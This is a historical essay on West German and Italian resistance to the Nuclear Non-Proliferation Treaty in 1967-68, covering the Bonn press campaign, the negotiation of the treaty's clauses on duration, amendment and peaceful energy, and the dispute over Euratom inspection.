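The row had begun among specialists. Wilhelm Grewe, the ambassador to NATO, argued in print that a country's political rank and scientific progress depended on having nuclear weapons. At the end of January about sixty people attended the annual Wehrkunde defence conference in Munich. Two American strategists, Thomas Schelling and Hans Speier, tried to play the treaty down, but the others kept returning to it with what the *Frankfurter Allgemeine* called scorn and protest. Even Helmut Schmidt, the SPD's leader in the Bundestag, said that Bonn could sign only if other abstaining countries also thought it advisable.

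The publisher Axel Springer's newspapers then took up the cause. Between 10 and 21 February his tabloid *Bild* ran headlines such as "The dictate of the atomic giants" and "We do not want to become a nation of beggars". The journalist Sebastian Haffner, in the magazine *Stern*, said the performance reminded him of campaigns under Goebbels, with a few solo voices striking up the main themes before the whole orchestra came in. He thought it had made factual discussion almost impossible.

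The party meetings were not much calmer. On 16 February Kiesinger and Rainer Barzel, the leader of the CDU/CSU deputies, had to intervene to keep criticism in their own group from getting out of hand. Kiesinger also wrote to Adenauer asking for restraint and talked to Strauss. The slogans soon died down, but they had already led other non-nuclear countries to start distancing themselves from Bonn when raising their own objections.

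The campaign against the treaty was also useful to the government. Kiesinger said on 27 February that it had been too loud but had helped his negotiating position. On 27 April the Bundestag debated nuclear arms and nuclear energy on a motion from the opposition FDP. The Deutscher Bundestag's *106. Sitzung* (1967) lists Kiesinger, Brandt, Schmidt and the science minister, Gerhard Stoltenberg, among the speakers. Stoltenberg said it had been useful that people had argued so broadly and so sharply. Günter Diehl, a former head of planning in the Foreign Office, told Küntzel in 1990 that Kiesinger had welcomed some resistance for tactical reasons. Kiesinger could tell the nuclear powers that the treaty would not win a broad majority without concessions, but this would work only if the quarrel at home was believable. Diehl was recalling events from more than twenty years earlier, but Kiesinger's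 remark at the time supports him.

### Rank and reunification

The slogans reflected at least six separate objections, some much stronger than others. Grewe put the objection about West Germany's rank most forcefully. In late January he told Harlan Cleveland, the American ambassador to NATO, that West Germany had accepted its inequality with Britain and France in the hope that it was temporary. The treaty, he said, would make that inequality formal and permanent, whereas the shared fleet had aimed at equality in the long term. He asked how the United States could want to sign something "with so overt an anti-German purpose".

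The treaty's advocates answered that Bonn would be giving up only what it had already renounced or could never hope to get. Opponents replied that making a promise to allies was different from making it to a traditional enemy. When Brandt visited Washington in February, the Americans promised him a disarmament clause in the preamble, so that the nuclear powers would at least declare some intentions of their own. They could not offer equality, because a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons has to treat countries that have them differently from those that do not.

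The CDU defence minister, Gerhard Schröder (not the later chancellor), wanted to keep at least the option of defensive nuclear weapons open for the distant future. Both superpowers were then working on anti-ballistic missiles, which used nuclear warheads to destroy incoming ones. According to a State Department record, Knappstein had already asked about these on 13 January, and Foster had told him that the treaty did not treat any nuclear weapons as purely defensive. George Bunn added that the treaty would not cover interceptors with ordinary explosives or lasers, which researchers were studying.

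The objection about reunification was that Bonn would give Moscow something valuable and get nothing back. West German politicians seldom said this in public, and the fullest version is by an American, in Hughes (1967), *Has West Germany Decided to Try to Scuttle the Non-Proliferation Treaty*, dated 8 April. Moscow had long wanted to be sure that Bonn would never have a share in nuclear weapons. West German officials had always hoped to get something in return for abstaining, and some had seen the shared fleet as a bargaining counter for this purpose. On 21 February, the London *Times* suggested that they kept quiet because the real aim of some Germans was to hold a trump card for reunification, and Germany would immediately be completely isolated if it said so.

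Washington had no real answer to this, since it could not make Moscow give anything in return. The best counter-argument came from Herbert Wehner, the SPD minister for all-German affairs, who reportedly said that West Germany could lose its image as a troublemaker only by making many concessions in advance, including the treaty. Several East European governments had indicated that a West German signature would meet their demand that Bonn renounce nuclear weapons. But in April Hughes thought that most officials in Bonn saw the treaty as an accommodation between the superpowers, and that some feared it would harden the division of Germany.

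### A European force and the nuclear industry

Kurt Birrenbach, the CDU deputy who chaired his party's committee on the treaty, raised the strongest objection concerning Europe. He thought a true European federation highly unlikely, but he could imagine a central authority that might in time take control of a common force of French and perhaps British nuclear weapons, and he feared the treaty would rule this out. He had understood the text correctly, since the American answer on whether a united Europe could inherit a member's nuclear status covered only a new federal state. Up to 70 deputies opposed the treaty partly for this reason. Brandt was much less worried. He told journalists in late January that the question was unimportant, because a united Europe would not be bound by commitments made before it existed.

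The fear for industry had the widest support, including among people who wanted to sign, and it suited public debate better than the other fears. The introduction to Huemer (1967), *Zur Strategie der Kriegsverhinderung*, an Austrian writer's essay on the treaty, noted that West Germans emphasized technical progress because their country had already renounced nuclear weapons. Brandt told the Bundestag in February that the treaty must not widen the technological gap between nuclear and non-nuclear countries. He wanted access to the "spin-off", the civilian knowledge gained from weapons work, and worried about a ban on nuclear explosions for projects such as digging canals. Other politicians feared that IAEA inspectors from Communist countries would steal industrial secrets.

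The Americans had more to offer on civil nuclear technology than on any other issue. On 21 February Johnson proposed to the disarmament conference in Geneva that the treaty promise all its members the full benefits of peaceful nuclear technology. Washington offered to carry out peaceful nuclear explosions for other countries, since a device built for digging could also serve as a bomb. Grewe took the offer as further proof of inferiority. To ease fears of espionage, the Americans pointed out that a country could refuse any particular inspector. They also assured Bonn that it could go on developing fast breeder reactors, which make more plutonium than they use. The question of whose inspectors would check West German plants was harder and took years to settle.

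Experts disagreed about how much there was to fear. Karl Wirtz, a reactor specialist, told the cabinet's defence council in February that doing without the spin-off would not damage West German research, and most of the ministers were reportedly relieved. On 21 February the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker told the CDU/CSU deputies that the draft would harm both industry and science. The nuclear industry played little part in the campaign. Its association, the Deutsches Atomforum, published its first critical statement only on 27 February, after Stoltenberg had urged it to, and the trade journal *atomwirtschaft* criticised the hysteria. Küntzel concludes that fear for future business cannot explain the outcry. He seems right about its scale, but Brandt and Schmidt both supported the treaty in principle and had no obvious reason to invent the worry.

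### Moscow's pretexts and Washington's silence

Werner Marx, a CDU defence specialist, feared that the Soviet Union would use the treaty to obstruct West German research by claiming that civilian projects were secretly meant for weapons. Others expected Moscow to denounce any new defence arrangement in Western Europe as a violation of the treaty. On 3 February Knappstein gave Rusk a memorandum repeating the request for a binding Soviet interpretation, to keep Moscow from having a veto over how Western Europe organised its defence. Brandt came home from Washington a week later with only a promise that the Americans would show Moscow their own interpretation.

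The worry had some basis. Bonn wanted to be able to veto the firing of American nuclear weapons from its soil, and the Americans had said that the treaty allowed this. The Soviet embassy in Bonn argued that a right of veto presupposed an organisation that controlled nuclear weapons, which the treaty forbade. When Knappstein raised this on 13 January, Foster replied that the only machinery needed was the chancellor and the president. Meeker said that a veto was the opposite of a transfer. Knappstein suggested that Moscow might still argue that the power to block the firing of a weapon implied some influence over the decision to fire it, but he admitted that this was rather Hegelian.

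The complaint that the superpowers had made their deal first was largely justified. In October 1966 Rusk decided to try the new wording on the Soviets before raising it with the allies, because he saw no use in stirring them up until he knew Moscow was serious. According to Küntzel, West German diplomats who asked that autumn what was going on got contradictory or misleading answers. Brandt did not see the agreed formula until 16 December.

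After that the Americans consulted Bonn almost constantly. Berndt von Staden, a counsellor at the West German embassy in Washington, brought new questions to the American disarmament agency nearly every day, until Adrian Fisher asked him for a few days' rest because his staff's work had come to a standstill. The National Security Archive's copy of the background paper for Adenauer's funeral describes the consultation since December as patient and exhaustive, and notes that most of the recent changes in the text were made in response to German requests.

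On 26 April, the day after the funeral, Kiesinger told Johnson that the "quality" of the consultations had disappointed him. According to the *New York Times*, Johnson lost his temper and shouted that he had the best secretary of state in the world. A government spokesman called the conversation friendly, open and cordial, but Kiesinger later described it as a rough argument.

### The American diagnosis

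The funeral paper, dated 21 April, reduced all these objections to one unspoken issue, reunification. It predicted that the latest changes would remove most of the difficulties with the wording. Kiesinger would then have to decide whether German interests could be reconciled with the idea of the treaty itself.

Two weeks earlier, Hughes had gone further. He thought Bonn's considered policy might now be to kill the treaty, provided that it could avoid the blame. He argued that Bonn disliked the treaty's basic restrictions, which no redrafting could remove. In a sentence that William Burr also quotes in *Questions Pondered by State Department Intelligence in Recently Declassified Reports*, he wrote that Bonn did not want to consign itself permanently to nuclear "have-not" status. He also thought it wanted to keep open the option of a national nuclear force in case its defence ever required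 one. His evidence was that Bonn raised new questions as soon as the Americans had answered the old ones, pressed for changes that Moscow was bound to reject, and argued on 4 April that each ally should be able to stop the draft from going to Geneva.

There is little evidence that Bonn planned to wreck the treaty. Hughes admitted that he had no direct evidence of such a decision, either by the cabinet or by Kiesinger and Brandt personally. On 1 March he had noted that no critic seemed to want West Germany to start a weapons programme at that time. Burr points out that Hughes's bureau had misjudged the country before, in 1957, when it thought West German nuclear weapons were likely within ten years. A government seeking better terms would have behaved much like one trying to wreck the treaty, and Kiesinger's and Diehl's remarks about the value of resistance suggest that Bonn was bargaining.

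The narrower diagnosis, about reunification, is more convincing. It explains why concessions on industry did little to quieten the critics, and it is consistent with the *Times* and with Alois Mertes's worry about the Western commitment to reunification. But it goes too far in tracing every difficulty to reunification, since Grewe, for example, cared at least as much about equality with Britain and France.

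### From refusal to reluctant consent

Strauss rejected the treaty outright. In his letter of 15 February he told Kiesinger that Bonn must not sign out of fear of world opinion or "under the pressure of the American blackmail", and mentioned reports that Washington might cut off enriched nuclear fuel. He said he would never agree to a cabinet decision in favour and would fight it inside the government and then in public. He also threatened to break up the coalition. He once reportedly urged Kiesinger to get de Gaulle to oppose a West German signature, so that France would take the blame, but Kiesinger refused.

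Grewe opposed the treaty in a different way, by pressing for a better text. The summaries in the Institut für Zeitgeschichte's *Akten zur Auswärtigen Politik der Bundesrepublik Deutschland 1967* (1998), an edition of Foreign Office documents, show that he called the American text unacceptable on 4 January and urged the government to secure a tolerable one. He wanted it to leave room for the non-nuclear allies to gain a larger nuclear role in NATO, and he wanted a treaty that not every state could join. Moscow was unlikely to accept this, having just spent two years working to rule out the shared fleet. Swidbert Schnippenkoetter, Bonn's disarmament commissioner, negotiated hard over the text with a list of about fifty points, while condemning the superpowers' approach in public. Küntzel thinks he probably wrote an anonymous article in *Die Welt* on 11 February, which argued that the treaty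 was incompatible with NATO and warned the government not to commit itself to signing, even with reservations. Such officials could sincerely say they wanted a good treaty, but they were unlikely to get one on their terms.

Brandt, by contrast, cabled from Rome on 3 January that West Germany could hardly avoid signing and should therefore press its interests "vigorously and persistently" together with other non-nuclear states. He compared continuing to pursue something like the shared fleet to hopping after the end of a sausage that nobody could catch. He even wondered whether Bonn might gain more room for manoeuvre by adding to its 1954 pledge and also renouncing the acquisition, co-ownership and control of nuclear weapons.

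Most deputies were somewhere between Strauss and Brandt. On 21 February the American embassy counted very few outright supporters of the draft as it stood. A majority of the SPD thought resistance useless because Bonn would have to sign anyway. The rest of the SPD and most of the CDU wanted assurances, above all about industry, and no more than 70 deputies would vote against the treaty even if the text improved. Grewe himself conceded that West Germany could hardly hold out alone without suggesting that it wanted a bomb.

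## Which parts of the treaty did Bonn and Rome change?

West Germany could hardly refuse the treaty alone, so its diplomats set out to change it. They could not change Articles I and II, because Washington and Moscow would not reopen what they had settled in December 1966, but the rest was still open. Bonn asked for a fixed first term, a separate article on peaceful nuclear energy, and a rule that no majority could impose an amendment on a state that had not accepted it. The treaty of July 1968 includes all three, but other governments also asked for them, and some supplied more of the wording than Bonn did.

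Washington and Moscow submitted an incomplete draft of the treaty to the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva in August 1967, a complete one in January 1968 and a revised one in March. They made the last changes at the United Nations on 31 May. The main clauses changed as follows.

| Clause | American drafts, spring 1967 | Joint draft, August 1967 | Treaty, July 1968 |
|---|---|---|---|
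| Peaceful nuclear energy | In the preamble, then in an article | Short separate article | Longer article, with a duty to share equipment and knowledge |
| Duration | Unlimited | Unlimited | 25 years, then a majority vote on extension |
| Review | After five years, then every five if a majority asks | Once, after five years | After five years, then every five if a majority asks |
| Amendment | Binding on all, then only on states that accept | Binding on all | Binding only on states that accept |
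| Withdrawal | Three months' notice | Three months' notice | Three months' notice |
| Peaceful explosions | Promise in the preamble | Promise in the preamble | Article V |

### How Bonn worked on the text

Schnippenkoetter, the disarmament commissioner, planned the policy, chaired the committee that co-ordinated it and led the talks abroad. On 3 February 1967 the Federal Defence Council, the cabinet committee responsible, gave him a working staff of ten to fifteen people from the chancellery and four ministries. It included the reactor specialists Wolf Häfele and Karl Wirtz from the Karlsruhe research centre. Küntzel reports that the staff's motto was "not to impede, but even to foster" peaceful nuclear energy, a pun on William Foster's name.

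Schnippenkoetter may not have fully wanted all this to succeed. Egon Bahr, Brandt's head of planning, thought Schnippenkoetter had always meant to wreck the talks on West German accession, or at least to drag them out until the next election. Brandt could restrain Schnippenkoetter to some extent. In January 1968 he told his officials not to overload the negotiations with countless new requests. A week later he rejected Schnippenkoetter's draft instructions to the Washington embassy and decided to send Rusk a much shorter letter, limited to the points the Defence Council had agreed.

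The Americans heard most of the demands first. About a hundred lawyers, engineers, economists and officers had helped draw up Schnippenkoetter's list for the Washington talks in the spring of 1967. His delegation had no authority to conclude anything, so it cabled Bonn for instructions every day. One round reportedly lasted nine days. American officials had earlier West German statements on computer and read them back when the delegation changed its position.

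Bonn also worked through NATO, since it had no seat in Geneva. The Council in Brussels and Paris went through the drafts word by word, with Grewe speaking for West Germany. In February 1967, at West German and Italian urging, the allies refused to let Washington present a draft in Geneva. In April they let the Americans continue talks with Moscow but did not endorse the text. They did not agree to let an incomplete draft go forward until 17 May. The Germans and Italians gave way reluctantly, according to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's classified history of its work under Johnson.

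Other countries without nuclear weapons could raise the same objections without arousing as much suspicion, and West German diplomats encouraged them to. But these countries shared few of Bonn's concerns. Japan shared its worry about industry but not its attachment to Euratom. India and Sweden wanted a treaty that bound the nuclear powers more tightly, which was not Bonn's main concern. An attempt to work with Japan and India reportedly ended under American pressure, because Washington feared it would encourage supporters of an Indian bomb.

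### Italy's campaign from the inside

Italy, unlike West Germany, had a seat on the Geneva committee. It supported the treaty until the end of 1966. In January 1967 Grewe began discussing common tactics with the Italian foreign ministry, and from then on the two governments resisted the treaty together in NATO, whose Italian secretary-general, Manlio Brosio, also thought it harmful to the alliance.

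Küntzel explains Italy's campaign to change the treaty better than observers at the time, who thought Rome was simply following Bonn. In his account, part of the Italian political elite objected to a treaty that treated countries unequally, and the government also believed that West Germany had to join, so the text had to suit Bonn. The campaign had little support at home. In March 1967 more than sixty leading physicists wrote an open letter to the foreign minister, Amintore Fanfani, in favour of the treaty.

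Italy also made some demands of its own. On 1 August 1967 Fanfani proposed that the nuclear powers sell nuclear material to other countries at less than the world price and pay part of the proceeds into a UN fund for developing countries. The Americans thought this was too much to concede in return for signatures, and the Soviets also disliked it. Rome also wanted American fuel for a nuclear-powered warship, and Washington gave it a memorandum confirming that the treaty would not prevent this.

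Italian diplomats sometimes went further than their allies liked. In September 1967, American officials were concerned that the Italian representative in Geneva might have given the impression that the West was considering dropping inspections from the treaty altogether, according to a more detailed volume of the agency's history that the U.S. Department of State released in 2018.

### Peaceful energy becomes an article

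The American draft of 3 April 1967 put the right to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and to trade in nuclear material and equipment, in the preamble, which states the parties' intentions and helps lawyers interpret the articles but is not binding. Schnippenkoetter's talks in Washington ended in the week of 10 to 14 April. The redraft of 17 April, published by the National Security Archive, moved the same right into a paragraph of the article on inspection, which would make it binding. The timing makes it very likely that the West Germans brought about this change.

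This wording changed again before it became the final Article IV. In May the Americans accepted a short Soviet text in its place. The new text called the right to peaceful nuclear energy "inalienable" and gave it a separate article, but it provided only for an exchange of information and no longer mentioned trade in material and equipment. At the NATO ministers' meeting in Luxembourg in June, Brandt said the new version was less favourable than the old one.

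Mexico did more than Bonn to improve Article IV, on the peaceful uses of nuclear energy. In the autumn of 1967 the superpowers revised the article along lines proposed by Mexico, which circulated further amendments at the United Nations in May 1968. The Americans feared that accepting any change would "open (the) floodgates", as they told their embassies in Latin America, and persuaded the Mexicans not to submit the amendments formally. The superpowers nevertheless changed the article on 31 May. The earlier draft had entitled the parties to take part in the exchange of information for peaceful nuclear purposes. The revision also committed them to facilitate the exchange, and the final text covers equipment and materials as well as information.

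Neither Bonn nor Rome got a guaranteed supply of nuclear fuel. The Americans promised the West Germans fuel for peaceful projects under adequate safeguards, but turned down their proposal for a secret written understanding. In early 1968 Italy asked for an "inalienable right" to nuclear material, and Foster answered that the article already covered supply. The Italians then prompted the Maltese ambassador, Arvid Pardo, to raise the matter again in New York, where Fisher urged him to drop it.

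### Duration and withdrawal

Both superpowers had proposed a treaty of unlimited duration in 1965, and the American redraft of April 1967 kept that provision. Bonn wanted a term of five to ten years. Kiesinger was said to need a limit of perhaps fifteen years to make the treaty acceptable to his own party, and in October 1967 Brandt reportedly asked Rusk for a first term of no more than five. Küntzel points out that using the right to withdraw in an emergency was hardly more realistic for West Germany than flatly refusing to sign. If the treaty expired, however, Bonn could leave it quietly or bargain again.

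Italy and Japan first tried to link the treaty's duration to disarmament, by letting a party leave if the nuclear powers had made no progress towards it after five years. In February 1967 Rusk told the Italian ambassador that Moscow would never accept this, and that Italy seemed to be rejecting the idea of non-proliferation. Italy then made a more technical proposal in Geneva. The treaty would last for a number of years still to be agreed, and any government that did not give notice six months before the end would stay in for another term of the same length.

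Under the Italian plan each state would have decided for itself whether to extend the treaty. The Americans proposed instead that a conference decide after twenty-five years, with each party free to leave afterwards. The Soviets agreed to the conference but removed the freedom to leave. In mid-January 1968 the Americans conceded this in return for Soviet acceptance of the American wording of the inspection article, the only version Bonn had been willing to accept.

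Bonn and Rome had therefore obtained a first term, though a much longer one than they wanted. They had not obtained the right for each state to leave when that term ended, which was their reason for wanting one. Kiesinger saw this at once and told the Defence Council on 22 January that the rule allowing a majority to extend the treaty was unsatisfactory.

The withdrawal clause hardly changed. West German officials wanted a date on which a state could leave without giving reasons. Politicians also suggested events that should count as grounds for leaving, including the end of NATO, the superpowers building missile defences, and threats by a nuclear power. Brazil and Romania wanted an easier procedure too. The American delegate Samuel De Palma thought it reasonable to ask a departing state to explain itself publicly and to let the Security Council discuss the reasons. Bonn had to settle for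 stating how it would interpret the clause. In March 1969 Brandt told the Bundestag that the government should withdraw without delay if anyone seriously tried to obstruct West Germany's peaceful use of nuclear energy.

### Amendment and review

The Soviet draft of 1965 let a majority that included all the nuclear powers change the treaty for everyone. Foster reluctantly accepted this rule in 1966 in exchange for a review conference, which Moscow had thought unnecessary. The rule was alarming for non-nuclear countries, because they could be bound by changes they had not accepted.

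According to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the West Germans asked that amendments require the approval of every country with a nuclear reactor, as well as every nuclear-armed state. The Americans refused but offered the rule from the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, under which an amendment binds only the states that ratify it, and included it in their redraft of 17 April. Moscow insisted on the earlier rule through the August draft, and Brandt raised the point again in October. The Soviets gave way in January 1968. In the final text, an amendment also needs the approval of every party on the IAEA's governing board. Countries with large nuclear industries usually sit on that board, so the clause gives reactor countries something close to the special position Bonn had asked for, and no other procedural clause comes as close to the original West German demand.

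Credit for the review clause is harder to assign. The joint draft of August 1967 provided for a single conference after five years. Japan asked for regular ones, and in early 1968 Sweden proposed one every five years if a majority of the parties wanted it. Britain proposed that the conferences also check whether the parties were fulfilling the aims in the preamble. Moscow and Washington accepted both amendments in March. But the American redraft of April 1967 had already contained both ideas.

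The explanation probably lies in how the Americans prepared that redraft. According to a note at the start of the National Security Archive's copy, a double asterisk marked a change that Washington accepted but thought more likely to succeed if it came up during the Geneva discussions. The agency's history likewise records that Washington at first preferred to leave the wording on peaceful energy to the non-aligned countries. A government could therefore get credit in Geneva for a proposal that the Americans had agreed to months earlier, often after talking to the West Germans. Or the Americans may have wanted the clause anyway, without anyone having to persuade them.

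### Explosions and disarmament

In return for the ban on peaceful nuclear explosives, the draft preamble of April 1967 said that the nuclear powers should make the benefits of such explosions available to other parties without discrimination, at a price that excluded research costs. Mexico proposed turning this promise into an article, which became Article V. Brazil and India fought the ban hardest but failed to prevent it.

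Sweden and Canada insisted that any peaceful nuclear explosion arranged between two countries be supervised internationally, in case it was cover for something else. Ethiopia's delegate feared that the nuclear powers would charge monopoly prices, and De Palma assured him that foreign customers would pay the same as American ones.

The superpowers yielded very little on disarmament. Bonn wanted a more concrete obligation and a list of measures in the preamble, and Romania, India, Brazil and Spain asked for more than that. Even a moderate Mexican amendment went too far for Washington and Moscow because it mentioned a complete ban on nuclear tests. In what became Article VI, they agreed to negotiate but not to disarm. Sweden then got them to name nuclear disarmament explicitly.

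The superpowers also refused to make the treaty's entry into force depend on which countries ratified it. West Germany wanted ratification by a majority of the fifty or so states with reactors, and Italy wanted to double the number of ratifications and require that they include advanced civil nuclear countries. Either rule would have let a handful of industrial states hold up the treaty, so the superpowers kept the requirement at forty ratifications. A West German clause against nuclear blackmail also failed. The Americans thought that the subject belonged in the United Nations, and that including it in the treaty would force them to discuss a Soviet proposal against using nuclear weapons on states that had none on their soil. That proposal would not have covered West Germany, which had thousands of them on its soil.

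### The two memoranda

Bonn set out its position for the Geneva committee twice. The memorandum of 7 April 1967 asked for a link between the treaty and disarmament, free use of nuclear energy, respect for Euratom's inspectors, and a promise from the nuclear powers to behave well towards states that had renounced the bomb, but it made few exact proposals. Bonn worded it so that anyone who called West Germany a troublemaker over it would also be accusing the other non-nuclear countries.

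The memorandum of 6 March 1968, which Schnippenkoetter wrote himself, was more specific but much less useful. Bonn asked for six changes: firmer duties to disarm, automatic reviews that covered the preamble, inspection of the nuclear powers' civilian plants, a ban on threats and blackmail, a more flexible duration, and a different rule on entry into force. Delegates received it on Friday 8 March, about two weeks after they had finished debating the January draft. Washington and Moscow put forward the revised text on Monday 11 March. That text extended the reviews to the preamble, but the change came from the British amendment.

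Küntzel cites a Basel newspaper's report that Britain and the United States declined to submit the memorandum to the committee and that the Italians were also reluctant. He adds that Bonn could circulate its two memoranda at the United Nations only after Poland had distributed an attack on West Germany there. Schnippenkoetter maintained that the reception in Geneva had been good throughout. The late timing does not establish his motive, since he might have sent the paper either to delay the treaty or simply to put his government's position on record.

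### How much of the text was Bonn's?

Küntzel claims that no non-nuclear government influenced the treaty's wording more than Bonn. He accuses Bonn of using this influence to keep nuclear exports free and to make their military use harder to detect, and so helping to produce a weak treaty. He wrote before the Foreign Office opened its files, and relied heavily on interviews with the diplomats concerned, who had some reason to overstate their own importance.

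The American records for the spring and autumn of 1967 largely support his claim. The background paper for Adenauer's funeral credited Bonn with most of the recent changes, and a West German, Häfele, wrote the words of one of them. The sixth paragraph of the preamble supports research into checking the flow of nuclear material with instruments "at certain strategic points". Häfele received a mandate during the Washington talks to draft language on this principle, and his text replaced a vaguer American paragraph between 3 and 17 April. Bonn also had an advantage that Mexico and Sweden lacked. Soviet negotiators told Foster privately that West Germany had to join before the nuclear powers completed their own ratification.

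He overstates West Germany's role in the treaty's provisions on peaceful nuclear energy. He says the West Germans developed the idea of compensation for renouncing the bomb in January 1967 and brought it into the international debate, and that it became Article IV. Bonn certainly pressed for it early. But the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency describes the demand as general among the non-nuclear countries, and the duty to share peaceful nuclear technology, which makes the article valuable to them, was added only after Mexico and others had pressed for it in New York.

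Mexico has a stronger claim than West Germany or Italy to have shaped the articles added after August 1967. Articles V and VII, on peaceful explosions and nuclear-free zones, began as Mexican proposals, and the superpowers revised Articles IV and VI partly in response to Mexican amendments. Sweden obtained the regular reviews, the mention of nuclear disarmament, and a reference in the preamble to ending nuclear tests. West Germany had the most influence on the clauses that determined how tightly the treaty would bind industrial countries like itself. In April 1968 the press service of the FDP, then in opposition, reported that Washington had taken 23 West German requests into account and hoped Bonn would now sign, but Bonn was still not ready to do so.

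## Why did inspection of Euratom nearly stop the treaty?

The West German request that took longest to settle concerned inspection. When Washington and Moscow submitted their draft in August 1967, they left Article III, on safeguards, blank. They agreed on its wording only on the morning of 18 January 1968, hours before they presented the complete treaty in Geneva. In between, American officials thought more than once that the treaty might fail over the article, and two senior ones proposed giving up compulsory inspection.

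### Two sets of inspectors

Euratom's inspectors already checked civilian nuclear material in all six member states, including France. Euratom also legally owned that material, and officials of the host countries could not enter four of its facilities without its consent. William Foster explained this to the Soviets in August 1967, according to a history released by the U.S. Department of State. Dealing with each country separately would have made the IAEA interfere with these arrangements.

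Moscow called Euratom's system self-inspection, because all its members belonged to NATO. In a memorandum to Bonn of 31 January 1967, which Küntzel summarises, the Americans illustrated the Soviet objection by asking who would rely on an imaginary "Arabatom", an inspectorate that a few members of the Arab League had set up for themselves. Rusk said that he trusted Euratom's inspectors himself but had to convince 120 other countries.

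The Soviet government would have preferred no article to one that recognised Euratom. It was the Americans who insisted on inspection. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had proposed IAEA safeguards for non-nuclear states in May 1964, and members of Congress helped get them into the treaty. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World*, a collection of documents on the negotiations, quotes American officials who regarded inspection as a "key element" in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

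Bonn did not want two sets of inspectors checking the same material. It also feared that some IAEA inspectors would be spies from Communist countries or commercial rivals. The treaty would also exempt countries with nuclear weapons from inspection, giving their industries an advantage.

France was a particular worry because it did not intend to sign the treaty, and only Euratom's inspectors checked its civilian plants. If the IAEA took over inspection in the other five countries and Euratom's system collapsed, France would have no inspectors. Roberto Gaja of the Italian foreign ministry warned the Americans in September 1967 that France would then attract nuclear investment from its neighbours. John Leddy, the assistant secretary of state responsible for Europe, doubted this.

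### The guillotine

In November 1966 the superpowers agreed on a sentence that would put all peaceful nuclear activity in non-nuclear countries under IAEA safeguards. The State Department already expected trouble with Bonn over Articles I and II, so it held the sentence back for two months and softened it with the words "as soon as practicable". Under the version Bonn received in January 1967, the IAEA would either use a transition period to check whether Euratom's system was adequate or carry out inspections itself. On 10 February the Euratom Commission told the member governments that the text was unacceptable, and Washington withdrew it.

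The American draft of 3 April was more favourable to Euratom, whose inspectors could continue their work while the IAEA verified that they did it effectively. But if the two organisations had not agreed on how to do this within three years of the treaty's entry into force, IAEA safeguards would apply automatically. According to Küntzel, the US Atomic Energy Commission had added this deadline against the State Department's wishes. West German critics called it a hand at the throat and a "guillotine". Their complaint was reasonable, because anyone who wanted the IAEA to replace Euratom could have stalled the talks for three years.

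The West Germans proposed a replacement sentence on 19 April, and the Americans accepted it in the NATO Council the next day. The National Security Archive's copy of the draft shows both versions. The new sentence still required agreement within three years, but it no longer set any consequence for missing the deadline. The April redraft also limited the duty to accept safeguards to nuclear material, and it required IAEA members as well as Euratom's to help the two organisations agree. Brandt presented the result to the Bundestag on 27 April. The Soviet delegation in Geneva rejected it the same day.

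In May Rusk wrote to Brandt that Washington would argue for the April text and, if that failed, consult the allies again. Under certain conditions it might then put the text forward alone and let Moscow take the blame for the deadlock. Bonn relied on this letter for the rest of the year.

### A Soviet offer, more or less

On 1 September 1967 the Soviet negotiator, Alexei Roshchin, offered Foster a compromise. Non-nuclear states would accept "International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards", but they could conclude the necessary agreements with the IAEA "either individually or together with other States". Talks would begin within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force, and the agreements would take effect within a further eighteen months. The text did not name Euratom, but the Soviet delegates told the Americans that Euratom could negotiate on its members' behalf.

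Küntzel gives a different account of the offer's origin, based on later disclosures by the American negotiator George Bunn. In this account, American and Soviet diplomats drafted the text together, and each side then sent it home as the other's proposal. This got around Rusk's promise not to change the American draft without consulting Brandt. In the agency's own history, Roshchin made the offer, but Bunn and a colleague had gone through the clauses with two Soviet delegates just beforehand, so the two accounts are similar. Bonn was told only about a private Soviet initiative.

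Ambassador Grewe objected in the NATO Council on 13 September that the text covered plants as well as material and left out the verification of Euratom's own system. He said the words "together with other States" did not fit Euratom, which was a supranational organisation rather than a group of states acting jointly. The cabinet added that writing the IAEA's rules into the treaty would freeze them, since any change might then need a treaty amendment. The Americans replied that the rules would not be frozen, and that the Soviets agreed.

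The British argued for leaving the text vague. They reasoned that Moscow might tolerate interpretations it could never accept as treaty language, as it had over Articles I and II, and that Euratom's potential supporters had a majority on the IAEA's board. They also thought the American draft still contained a guillotine clause and the Soviet draft did not.

It was unclear whether Euratom could use the right to negotiate. The French foreign minister, Maurice Couve de Murville, told the American ambassador in Paris that Euratom could not act without France, and that France would not take part. At about the same time, however, a French official in Vienna said that France would not object once the treaty was signed. Washington wanted Brandt to persuade the French to change their position. George McGhee, the American ambassador in Bonn, replied that such advice "will fall on deaf ears", because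 the Germans thought the United States had caused the treaty's problems and should solve them.

### Euratom's five principles

Brandt wrote to Rusk on 13 October that the April solution was the furthest Bonn could go. His government had already given up its demand that safeguards apply to every country, and then its demand that the treaty establish the principle of non-discrimination in peaceful nuclear energy. It would not accept "double controls" as well. He added that he was astonished at the insinuations West Germany attracted by being faithful to the Euratom treaty.

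The five non-nuclear members of Euratom could not agree on a text of their own. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg were readier than Bonn and Rome to work from the Soviet draft, and on 24 October the Dutch foreign minister, Joseph Luns, threatened to sign the treaty alone if nothing happened soon. The five foreign ministers settled that day for a list of principles, which their experts completed on 27 October:

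1. Safeguards must apply to nuclear material and not to facilities.
2. In Euratom countries they must rest on an agreement between Euratom and the IAEA.
3. Under that agreement the IAEA must verify Euratom's safeguards.
4. Until the agreement exists, other countries' obligations to supply Euratom and its members must continue.
5. Nothing in Article III, such as a time limit, may weaken Euratom's position in the negotiations.

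Küntzel points out that Euratom's members had now accepted the IAEA on their territory for the first time, though only on conditions. Bonn had also drafted its own article, which Adrian Fisher thought Moscow would never accept. When the other four did not support the draft, Berndt von Staden told the Americans that Bonn would not press for it. On 31 October the NATO Council let Washington resume talks with the Soviets.

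### A quarrel over word order

The American text of 2 November dropped the phrase "IAEA safeguards". Each non-nuclear state would instead accept safeguards "as set forth in an agreement" that it would negotiate with the IAEA, and the agreement would have to follow the IAEA's statute and safeguards system. The text also omitted a Soviet sentence that extended the procedures to facilities. Fisher assured Roshchin that safeguards under such an agreement could not conceivably be anything but IAEA safeguards. Roshchin found the wording evasive. The Soviet Union had persuaded its allies to accept inspection on the understanding that there would be a single system, and he did not know how to explain the change to them.

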